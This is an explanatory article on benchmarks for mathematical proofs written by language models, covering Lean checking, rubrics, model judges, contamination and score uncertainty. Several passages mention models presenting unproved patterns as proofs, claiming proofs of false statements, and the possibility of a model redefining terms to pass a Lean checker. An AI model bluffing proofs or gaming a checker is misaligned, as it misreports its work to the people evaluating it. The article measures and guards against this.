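# Benchmarks for mathematical proofs written by language models, and how grading standards change the scores

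## What a proof benchmark is

A proof benchmark is a test in which a language model writes complete proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and a grader, either a mathematician or another language model, marks each whole argument. The problems come from school olympiads, university mathematics and current research. Developers and journalists usually quote the result as one figure, such as a percentage of points or a count of problems solved, and that figure depends on the grader's rules as well as on the proofs.

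Most older tests of mathematical ability are final-answer benchmarks, which check the number or expression at the end of a solution and ignore the rest. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the latest models had effectively solved two of the best-known ones, GSM8K and MATH, and were close to the maximum score on several sets of competition problems.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

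A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2. A marker who sees only the answer gives the first calculation full credit.

It is also possible to answer a hard problem correctly without proving the answer. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for school students, asks for which positive integers k the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0), C(n,1), …, C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n. The answer is every even k. Odd k are easy to rule out, because for n = 2 the sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is not a multiple of 3 when k is odd. The hard part is proving that every even k works for all n. Someone who tries k = 2 and k = 4 for a few values of n, finds that they work and writes "all even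 k" has the right answer but no proof.

Petrov and colleagues had experts grade eleven models on that olympiad and found that models often extended a pattern from small cases in this way. In one attempt, QwQ correctly concluded that the solutions are the even numbers, but then boxed the single number 2 as its final answer. The researchers attribute this tendency to training on problems with one checkable answer. QwQ's four attempts at the problem averaged 0.0 points out of 7.

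Many problems have no final answer. When the task is "prove that P has a nonreal root", the question already states the conclusion, so reaching it deserves no credit. On one such problem, another model, Flash-Thinking, worked out the claim for one convenient polynomial, with roots 1, 2, …, n, and then asserted that it held for all polynomials.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on short-answer and proof problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI's o4-mini answered 67.9% of 400 short-answer problems correctly, slightly more than GPT-5's 65.6%. But on 30 basic proof problems, human graders gave GPT-5 59.0% of the points and o4-mini 37.6%. The two sets contain different problems, so the drop in scores doesn't cleanly measure the effect of grading the argument. Difficulty is unlikely to explain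 the drop, though, because more than a quarter of the short-answer problems are at the hardest olympiad level and none of the basic proof problems are. The strongest model in the study, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, scored higher on basic proofs (89.0%) than on short answers (80.0%).

### Three kinds of test

| Kind of test | What the model hands in | Who or what checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
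| Final answer | A number or expression | A program or model compares it with the known answer | IMO-AnswerBench, 400 problems |
| Written proof | An argument in prose | A person or a model reads it and gives a mark | IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems |
| Formal proof | A proof in a language such as Lean | A program checks every step | FrontierMath Erdős, 68 conjectures |

Checking a final answer is close to mechanical. The model that Luong and colleagues used for this agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. Grading a written proof takes judgement, because the grader has to decide whether a skipped step is obvious or is a gap, meaning a step the proof needs but does not justify. A formal proof removes that decision. The author states the theorem in a programming language for mathematics, most often Lean, and the kernel, the program at Lean's core, accepts the proof only if every inference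 follows.

### What Lean checks

A current example is FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organisation Epoch AI, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Open problems can be used as a test because nobody needs to know the answer in advance. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 and four other models resolved none. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

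A checker called Comparator decides whether a submission counts. The submission's theorem and every definition it depends on must be identical to the benchmark's copy, since a model could otherwise make the claim trivial by redefining a term. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Finally, Lean's kernel replays the entire proof in an environment separate from the one the model worked in.

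Lean benchmarks can differ in which proofs they accept. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models in Lean on 100 problems at the advanced undergraduate and graduate level. It accepts proofs that use the command native_decide, which decides a statement by running compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. FrontierMath Erdős rejects such proofs. Vals AI used to reject them too, but changed the rule because its instructions to the models had never forbidden the command. This changed seven models' scores by one problem each.

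Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians intended. When it accepts a proof, that shows the formal statement follows from the axioms. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), treats the match with the intended problem as a separate question that needs separate evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom give a case from an earlier project, in which an AI agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. The result for Problem 741 depended on the definition of "density", roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second; under a third it is still open.

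People have to check that a formal statement matches the original problem, and this can lag well behind the proofs. When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A proof may also pass a check without anyone understanding it. An OpenAI model's resolution of the unit distance conjecture, a problem of Erdős about points in the plane, ran to 18 pages of prose. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the prose could cite a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked, so the formal version had to build it from first principles. Adamczewski and Bloom write that experts can be confident GPT-6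 Astra's solutions are correct but have not yet properly "digested" them. To understand one of them, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices. In another, the formal theorem states only that a certain slowly growing function exists, while the argument behind it appears to give a specific one. A reader can find this stronger result in the argument, but the verdict "accepted" does not record it.

### Why graders still read prose

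One reason used to be that models wrote Lean badly, but this is largely no longer true for textbook mathematics. As of 29 October 2026, four systems had solved all 100 of Vals AI's problems, one of them at an average cost of $0.56 per problem. Research mathematics is harder to formalise because Lean's library may lack the definitions or background theorems it needs. A model can then have a correct argument but run out of budget before formalising it, so its score understates its mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom list this as a limitation of their benchmark.

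Lean also gives no partial credit. It rejects both a proof with one repairable slip and a page of nonsense, whereas a grader can tell them apart. No proof checker measures exposition or credit to earlier work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, had thirty reviewers grade written solutions for both, as well as for correctness. The best system it tested got nine of ten problems right, but a third of that system's responses received negative average scores for exposition.

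### One proof from problem to score

Grading a written proof takes several steps, and each involves choices that can change the result. The 2025 USAMO evaluation by Petrov and colleagues is simple enough to follow through every step.

Problem 1 is to prove that, for any fixed positive integers k and d, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d for every sufficiently large odd n. For example, if n = 11 and k = 3, then nᵏ is 1331, and its digits in base 22 are 2, 16 and 11, because 1331 = 2·22² + 16·22 + 11.

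The next component is the prompt, the text that the model receives with the problem. Here it included a notice that human judges would grade the answer, an instruction to include all steps, and a warning that stating the result alone would not be enough. Each model made four attempts. Graders saw most models' proofs without the model's name, but the proofs from five models added after the first round of grading were not fully anonymous.

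To judge a proof, a grader usually has a reference solution, which is a proof the organisers know to be correct. The USAMO publishes none, so the team collected solutions from an online olympiad forum and verified them. One solution to Problem 1 numbers the base-2n digits of nᵏ from the right, starting at 0. Digit i is ⌊nᵏ/(2n)ⁱ⌋ mod 2n, which equals ⌊r/(2n)ⁱ⌋, where r is the remainder of nᵏ on division by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹. For i < k, both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, so r is too. Since nᵏ is odd and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is even, r is not zero. Hence r is at least nⁱ⁺¹, and digit i is at least ⌊n/2ⁱ⌋. Since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ, there are at most k digits, so i is at most k − 1. Every digit is therefore at least ⌊n/2ᵏ⁻¹⌋, which is greater than d for every odd n above 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1).

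The team used such solutions to write a marking scheme, or rubric, which lists the steps that earn points. For Problem 1, the formula for the digits earns 1 point, the change of order earns 3, the lower bound earns 2, and the choice of a large enough n earns the last point. A proof gets that last point only if it also shows that nᵏ has at most k digits, so an otherwise perfect proof that assumes this gets 6 out of 7.

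Two experts graded each problem independently and wrote down their reasons. They could award points for approaches that the grading scheme did not cover. Newer evaluations use language models, called model judges, for much of this work. For the 2026 USAMO, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used three model judges and took the lowest mark when all three were within one point of each other. People then reviewed every solution.

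The last step turns marks into a headline score. Petrov and colleagues averaged each problem's marks over attempts and graders, then added the six averages, for a maximum of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.5 on Problem 1 and scored 10.3 in total, or about 25%. Other evaluations set a pass mark, the lowest mark at which a proof counts as correct, and report the share of proofs that reach it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) counts a problem as solved only if the jury gives the proof full credit. If a model's six proofs earn 7, 6, 6, 1, 0 and 0, it gets 48% of the points. It solves 17% of the problems with a pass mark of 7 and 50% with a pass mark of 6.

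### The scale from 0 to 7

The seven-point scale comes from the IMO. *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), a blog essay on olympiad grading, explains what the marks traditionally meant there and at the USAMO. Luong and colleagues reduced the scale to four levels for their benchmark, though their human graders could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

| Mark | Olympiad tradition (vEnhance) | IMO-ProofBench (Luong and colleagues) |
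|---|---|---|
| 7 | Solved | Correct, rigorous and complete |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could repair | Almost correct, with minor errors |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake away from the central idea | – |
| 2 | A lot of real progress | – |
| 1 | Significant, non-trivial progress | Mostly wrong, with some relevant results |
| 0 | Busy work or special cases only | Wrong or irrelevant throughout |

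Marks are not proportional to how much of a proof is complete. According to vEnhance, if a problem splits into two parts, either part alone would traditionally earn 2 points and both together 7. A proof marked 6 is therefore close to one marked 7 and very far from one marked 2. Marking schemes that add up points step by step depart from this tradition. Under the scheme for Problem 1 above, the first two steps alone earn 4 points, which is not on the traditional list of marks.

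Two evaluations can use the same scale but disagree about what earns each score. The criteria for a 1 are more generous in IMO-ProofBench than in traditional olympiad grading. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded proofs for the 2026 IMO under a much stricter rule, which gives 7 only to a complete argument and 0 whenever a step the argument depends on is unproved. An attempt that makes a lot of progress but is missing one central lemma earns 0 under this rule, while a traditional grader might give it 2 points.

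### Earlier evaluations and a shared name

Grading language models' written proofs is a recent practice. In 2023, Frieder and colleagues published GHOSTS, an evaluation of ChatGPT's mathematics that included full proofs. Petrov and colleagues note that it covered only two models, both older than the current models that reason at length before answering. In 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues graded models' proofs of IMO shortlist problems as either correct or incorrect. Both studies included problems that could have been in the models' training data. Petrov and colleagues avoided this by testing most of their models within hours of the 2025 USAMO's release.

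"ProofBench" is the name of two unrelated things. One is Vals AI's Lean test, described above, where a proof passes or fails. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a collection of 435 written proofs with experts' marks from 0 to 7, which serves mainly to test graders. IMO-ProofBench, from Luong and colleagues, is separate from both.

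## Where the problems come from

Proof benchmarks draw on five main sources: contests newer than the models, rewritten versions of older contest problems, university exams and textbooks, results in recent papers, and research not yet published. The source affects how hard the test is, how easy the proofs are to grade, and the risk of contamination, which is the presence of a problem or its solution in a model's training data.

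| Source | Difficulty | Contamination | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contests | Organisers choose it to suit people | Low if models take the test within days | Several solutions soon appear, but experts usually have to write the marking scheme |
| Rewritten contest problems | Authors can choose it | Lower than for the originals, though a model may recognise the idea | A reference solution exists and needs adapting |
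| University exams and textbooks | From routine exercises to doctoral level | High, because many solutions are online | Reference solutions exist but need checking |
| Results in new papers | Research level, but uneven | Low at first, then rising | The paper has a proof, but the grader has to know the field |
| Unpublished research | Usually the highest | Lowest while the solution stays private | Few people can do it |

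### New contests

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem written after its training ended. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore built the *MathArena* benchmark by running models on 2025 contests within hours or days of the problems' release. To estimate how much older contests inflate scores, they compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a short-answer contest for American school students, and used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 edition than expected from the human results, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent tournament.

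New contests sometimes contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though most of these were easy.

Contest organisers sometimes let their own juries grade a model's work. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* took part officially in the 2026 IMO, and the contest's graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The system's two automatic verifiers had estimated about 32. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes similar arrangements with two university contests in 2025. At the Putnam, the graders knew that an AI had written the solutions but not which one. At the Miklós Schweitzer contest, the organisers didn't tell the graders that any of the solutions came from an AI.

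Contests supply few problems, and strong models can approach the maximum score. Most proof contests have between six and twelve problems and take place once a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* has now retired all its contest benchmarks, including four proof contests, because the best models were too close to full marks and the problems were no longer new.

### Rewritten contest problems: IMO-ProofBench

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published IMO-ProofBench in November 2025. It has a basic set and an advanced set, each with 30 problems. The basic problems are mostly reworded from older contests and range from below IMO level to the IMO's medium difficulty. The advanced set is arranged as five IMO-style papers of six problems each. IMO medallists wrote three of these papers for the benchmark. The fourth is a rewritten version of the 2024 IMO, and the fifth is the 2025 USAMO, unchanged.

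Rewriting is meant to make a problem hard to recognise while keeping its mathematics. Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. The rewritten version defines A(r) as the fractional part of 2r and B(n, r) as A(r) + A(2r) + … + A(nr), then asks which positive r make n(n + 1)r − B(n, r) divisible by n for every positive integer n. Since n(n + 1)r equals 2r + 4r + … + 2nr, subtracting the fractional parts leaves ⌊2r⌋ + ⌊4r⌋ + … + ⌊2nr⌋, which is the original sum with α = 2r. A model that recovers the original sum can still reuse any published proof it has memorised, though rewriting makes this harder.

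Luong and colleagues tested five models on the original and rewritten versions of their separate set of 400 short-answer problems. Accuracy was 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the rewritten versions. Part of the drop may be due to added difficulty, since some rewritten problems include irrelevant details meant to distract the model.

Experts graded every proof, and the table gives their marks as percentages of the available points. Luong and colleagues later added GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to their online leaderboard, for the advanced set only.

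| System | Basic (30) | Advanced (30) | New problems (18) | IMO 2024, rewritten (6) | USAMO 2025 (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 89.0 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 76.2 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 83.8 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 40.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | – | 28.6 | 29.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | – | 23.3 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 76.2 |
| o3 | 54.8 | 20.5 | 15.1 | 4.8 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 | 59.0 | 20.0 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 19.0 |
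| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 7.1 | 33.3 |
| o4-mini | 37.6 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 7.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 16.7 |

Grok 4 Heavy got 76.2% on the USAMO, which had been public for almost four months, and 11.1% on the new problems. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model had adapted to problems like those it was trained on. Grok failed to respond to three of the new problems and got zero on them, but full marks on all three would only have raised its score on the new set to 27.8%. The new problems are probably not much harder than the USAMO, because Gemini Deep Think and GPT-5 did almost as well on them.

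Models can fail on problems that people find easy. One problem in the basic set, adapted from the 1994 USAMO, has 101 stones in a circle. Stone 101 is blue, the other odd-numbered stones are white and the even-numbered ones are red. You may repaint one stone at a time in any of the three colours, as long as neighbouring stones always differ. The task is to prove that you can never reach the same pattern with red and white swapped. The solution is to count how often a blue stone comes just before a white one, and subtract how often a white stone comes just before a blue one. Whenever you repaint a stone, both its neighbours must have the third colour, so its contributions to the difference cancel before and after the change. The difference is therefore an invariant, a quantity that never changes, but it is 1 at the start and would have to be −1 at the end. Luong and colleagues rate this problem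 below IMO level, yet no model they tested found a useful invariant.

By March 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia had the best expert-graded score on the advanced set, 91.9%, according to the leaderboard in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The problems and solutions had been public for four months by then, and Luong and colleagues had warned that future training data would probably include them.

### How closely ProofAutoGrader followed the experts

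Because expert marking is slow and expensive, Luong and colleagues also built ProofAutoGrader, a set of instructions for grading proofs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines for that problem. Unlike the experts, it can give only the four standard marks: 7, 6, 1 and 0.

Across 14 public models, ProofAutoGrader's average marks had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' averages on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced set was 0.87. These correlations are weak evidence that the marks are at the right level. A grader that gave every model ten percentage points too many would still have a correlation of 1, and Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader tends to mark too high. Errors on individual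 proofs also cancel out when marks are averaged over 30 problems.

Individual proofs are much harder to grade. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories of about equal size, so guessing would get about 25% right. The most accurate model, o3, got 54.0%. ProofAutoGrader is probably more accurate than this, because it has reference solutions and guidelines, which the models in this test did not have.

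ProofAutoGrader can be too lenient or too strict. One proof started from the condition 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt and assumed that the inequality would still hold after replacing the sum with something smaller, 4 times the fourth root of xyzt. The experts gave the proof 0, but ProofAutoGrader accepted the step. A geometry proof used an approach that the grading guidelines didn't cover, and its main lemma left out a condition that was easy to supply. An expert gave it 6, but ProofAutoGrader gave it 0.

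Later projects have had fairly good results with the grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) had experts mark two full runs without knowing the automatic scores, and found their marks highly consistent with those scores. The *Nemotron-Cascade 2* team gave ProofAutoGrader's instructions to a DeepSeek model instead of Gemini. When the team regraded another system's proofs this way, the score came within four points of the human score. The team still cautions that its results are not directly comparable with those of a project that used a different judge.

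### University problems: AdvancedMathBench

University courses provide more problems than contests and cover far more of mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 245 problems in two sets. The undergraduate set has 200 problems from course exams and textbooks. The qualifying set has 45, from graduate textbooks, a Chinese student contest and the exams that doctoral students must pass before they concentrate on research. The qualifying set covers graduate mathematics unevenly, since 14 of its problems are about graph theory and only five about analysis.

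Contamination is hard to avoid with problems from qualifying exams. One problem asks for a proof that every smooth complex projective curve of genus one is isomorphic to a cubic curve in the plane, a standard theorem that many textbooks prove. Kong and colleagues did not rewrite their problems, so a good score could partly reflect knowledge of standard proofs, which qualifying exams also test in people.

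To select the problems, Kong and colleagues had several leading models attempt each candidate. Another model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, checked every proof several times, and the team dropped problems whose proofs that model consistently accepted. Experts with doctoral-level training then reviewed the remaining problems and corrected the reference solutions.

A model judge also does the final grading. Kong and colleagues trained it from Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs. Most of these contained errors, and training on them made the judge reject too often, so the team added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' corrections. The finished judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds the proof correct every time. On 94 proofs not used in training, it rejected 20.6% of the correct ones and accepted 15.0% of the incorrect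 ones.

| Model | Undergraduate (200) | Qualifying (45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 28.9% |

Each figure is the share of proofs the judge passed, averaged over four attempts. The table does not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models, so it does not show what the best current systems can do.

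The judge's errors also affect the scores. The judge passes 79.4% of correct test proofs and 15.0% of incorrect ones, so if a share q of a model's proofs is correct, it should pass 0.794q + 0.150(1 − q) of them. Solving this for GPT-5.5's score of 64.5% gives q = 77%. The correction can't be exact, because the 94 test proofs came from a collection chosen to be difficult to judge. On the qualifying set, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored only 2.2%, but a false acceptance rate of 15% would have given it about 15% even if all its proofs had been wrong.

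### Problems from research

Recent papers are a much larger source. *LemmaBench* (2026), which turns lemmas from new papers into self-contained problems, can draw on hundreds every week. The source paper's proof can serve as a reference solution, but it is usually online, where a model could find it. *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore builds new sets of questions from recent papers every month, retires them after three months and gives models no internet access. A model almost always scores very similarly on sets from before and after its release, which suggests that contamination has had little effect.

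*Beyond Benchmarks* avoids grading research proofs written in prose. In one of its tests, BrokenArXiv, the model is asked to prove a claim that a recent paper has shown to be false. Any proof it offers must be wrong, so the judge only has to identify what the model did. The model gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 2 for admitting failure and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false. A model that always gives up would score 66.7%, so the test measures honesty about proofs more than the ability to write them. In 168 responses to the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof.

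Problems drawn from unpublished research, which First Proof uses, give the best protection against contamination, but suitable ones are scarce and need specialist graders. Balunovic and colleagues point out that when problems are kept private, outsiders cannot check the results and the owners may give some developers access but not others.

### Removing the problems that models already solve

A benchmark on which every model scores 95% is not very informative, so its makers often drop the easy problems. This lowers every score, and the scores no longer describe the original collection. For example, Kong and colleagues left problems that models could reliably solve out of AdvancedMathBench's undergraduate set, so GPT-5.5's 64.5% on that set doesn't mean that it fails a third of ordinary undergraduate proof problems.

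Filtering can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 problems, including 45 that both solve. If the benchmark's makers remove every problem A solved, A scores 0 on the remaining 40 and B scores 15, or 37.5%. If they filter with B instead, the scores are reversed.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows that having several models vote reduces this unfairness but doesn't eliminate it, because a model's vote can still lower its own score but never raise it. Suppose that four models, including A, vote and a problem stays if fewer than half of them solve it. When exactly one of the other three models solves a problem, A's result determines whether it stays. If A fails, the problem stays and counts against A. If A succeeds, the problem is removed and A gets no credit.

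This holds strictly only when the benchmark scores the same answers it used for filtering. New attempts can undo part of the penalty because some problems pass the filter by chance. A model that solves a problem half the time still fails four attempts in a row one time in 16. The Apex set in *Beyond Benchmarks* contains 12 short-answer problems on which GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 each failed all four attempts. Those models therefore started with a score of zero, and newer models have since reached 80%.

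There is less evidence that filtering changes the order of models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this on questions about language. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on two of the datasets, so a few answers could change a model's rank. No model rose in the ranking when its own base model had done the filtering. But in Li's study of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the order changed mainly among models that scored close to chance and among relatives of the models that had voted. Neither study covered proofs. AdvancedMathBench could have the same bias, since Kong and colleagues screened its problems with leading models, which they do not name.

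### How much a small set can show

Suppose a model proves 7 out of 10 problems. If the problems are a random sample from a large pool, the model's success rate on the whole pool could be quite different from 70%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For a score p on n problems, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval is about 40% to 89%. For 21 out of 30 it is 52% to 83%, and for 140 out of 200 it is 63% to 76%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many problems.

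GPT-5.5 scored 48.9% on the qualifying set of AdvancedMathBench, equivalent to 22 out of 45, which gives an interval of 35% to 63%. On the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench, o3 scored 20.5% and GPT-5 scored 20.0%, a difference of one mark out of 210.

It is tempting to make up for a lack of problems by asking for several proofs of each. This helps with only one of two kinds of luck. Repeated attempts show how much a model's results vary on the same problem, but they do not show how it would have done if the organisers had chosen other problems. If a model makes m attempts at each of n problems, the results are worth about

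nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. Four attempts at six problems give 24 proofs. If ρ is 0.5, these are worth fewer than ten separate problems, and even with unlimited attempts the figure never passes 12.

Some published margins of error treat repeated answers to the same problem as independent. Balunovic and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 55% on 20 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, with a margin of 10.9 points either way. They counted its four answers to each problem as separate trials, 80 in all. If GPT-5 had always got the same result on the same problem, the margin would have been 21.8 points. The right figure is somewhere in between. They also reran several models many times and found that the scores were stable, but this only tests how much luck in individual attempts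 affects a model's score on that particular contest.

On the 2025 IMO, GPT-5 averaged 2.3, 0.0, 1.8, 5.3, 6.8 and 0.0 points on the six problems, for a total of 16. The spread between problems implies a standard error of about 7 points in the total. More attempts at each problem would make the averages more precise, but wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only six problems.

Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty, because both face the same easy and hard ones. But six problems are few. A gap between two models can be tested by swapping their marks at random, problem by problem, and seeing how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Six problems allow 64 patterns of swaps. If one model wins on every problem, two of the 64 patterns, about 3%, produce a gap that large. If it ties or loses on even one, at least four do, which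 is more than 6%. A model therefore has to win on all six problems to pass the usual 5% threshold. GPT-5 finished 2.7 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 IMO, but that lead does not pass, because both models scored zero on two of the problems and Gemini did better on a third.

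## Reference solutions and marking schemes

Benchmark makers can give graders a reference solution to help them check a proof, and a marking scheme to help them decide how much credit an incomplete proof deserves. Without these, graders have only the problem and the proof, and they may have to check an argument they have never seen before.

If a proof breaks off halfway, a reference solution helps the grader see what is missing, but not whether the finished half deserves 1 point or 4. A marking scheme specifies how many points to give, but a grader who has only the scheme may struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar step is valid.

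### How people write a marking scheme

*Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) explains how to write a marking scheme for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO). The captain, who is in charge of grading one problem, tries to solve it, then reads the official solutions and some students' papers. For each solution, the captain notes the main milestones, weaker versions of them, claims that students might guess without proof, and common errors in otherwise complete papers. These notes become checkpoints, which earn points; zero-credit items; and deductions of a point or two from nearly complete proofs. The captain then tests the scheme on a few random papers.

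The captain also has to specify how the points combine because the marks for separate parts need not add up to 7, as in the two-part problem described earlier. An incomplete paper with several small observations often gets points only for the best one. Omitting an easy step can also lose more points than including it earns. For example, an otherwise complete induction proof may lose a point for omitting the base case, even though a paper that proves only the base case may earn none.

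Chen advises against giving a point for only mentioning a theorem. The student should have to apply the theorem to something in the problem and draw a conclusion, since otherwise a list of buzzwords would earn points.

Language models can write marking schemes too. For ProofBench, their collection of proofs with expert marks, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a scheme for each problem from its reference solutions. They told the model to reserve at least 4 of the 7 points for the main idea. In a trial on 36 problems, two experts rated the schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 meant as good as an expert's own. Both gave 35 of them a 2 or a 3. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final collection reasonable and of high quality.

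The main complaint about the model-written schemes was that many gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula, which Chen warns against. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution step by step. For one USEMO problem, the contest's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved. The model's scheme gave partial credit for steps in the official solution, so a student who proved a weaker bound in another way could get nothing.

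### A scheme for Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO

The problem is to prove that the base-2n digits of nᵏ are all greater than d for every sufficiently large odd n. The solution described earlier finds a formula for each digit and bounds it using a remainder. There is also a short proof by induction on k.

For k = 1, the only digit is n, which is greater than d once n is large enough. To go from k to k + 1, let a₀, a₁, … be the base-2n digits of nᵏ, starting from the right, and write each aᵢ as 2qᵢ + rᵢ, where rᵢ is 0 or 1. Multiplying aᵢ by n gives qᵢ·2n + rᵢn, so qᵢ carries over to the next place and rᵢn stays. Digit i of nᵏ⁺¹ is therefore qᵢ₋₁ + rᵢn, which is less than 2n, so nothing else carries.

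The last digit is n, because nᵏ⁺¹ is an odd multiple of n. Every other digit is at least qᵢ₋₁, which is half of aᵢ₋₁, rounded down. By the induction hypothesis, all the digits of nᵏ are greater than 2d + 1 when n is large enough, so all the digits of nᵏ⁺¹ are then greater than d. For example, 11² has digits 5 and 11 in base 22, and the rule turns these into 2, 16 and 11, the digits of 11³.

A scheme in Chen's style could cover both proofs as follows.

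| Mark | Formula and remainder | Induction on k |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Complete proof | Complete proof |
| 7 − 1 | Complete, except for showing that nᵏ has at most k digits | Complete, except for the case k = 1 |
| 2 | Proves that, for i < k, the remainder of nᵏ on division by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is a nonzero multiple of nⁱ⁺¹, but gets no further | Proves the rule for the digits of nᵏ⁺¹, but gets no further |
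| 0 | Writes down the digit formula without using it | Announces an induction but does not relate nᵏ⁺¹ to nᵏ |

Numerical examples, the last digit alone, and an unproved claim that the digits become large would also earn 0. A paper with both approaches gets the higher of its two marks, not the sum. Any other complete proof earns 7, and the captain decides the mark for an unusual incomplete one. Chen recommends leaving such cases to one person, so that similar papers get similar marks.

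### Rigid and loose marking

Petrov and colleagues' scheme for this problem covers only the first approach. A grader who applied it literally to the induction proof would give no points for the digit formula, for swapping the order of rounding down and taking the remainder, or for the lower bound, because the proof doesn't contain those steps. The proof could earn only the last point, for choosing a large enough n, so a complete and correct argument would get at most 1 out of 7. Petrov and colleagues avoided this by letting their graders give credit for other approaches.

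An attempt might contain the digit formula, the digits of 11³ in base 22 (2, 16 and 11), and the sentence "Each digit grows with n, so all of them exceed d once n is large enough." This attempt proves nothing important, because the claim that each digit grows is false. In base 26, the digits of 13³ are 3, 6 and 13, so the middle digit falls from 16 to 6 as n goes from 11 to 13.

A lenient grader could still give it 3 points out of 7: 1 for the formula, 1 of the 2 for the bound, because the claim looks like a bound that needs more justification, and 1 for choosing a large n. Even a grader who applied the scheme literally would give it the point for the formula, and so the same score as the complete induction proof.

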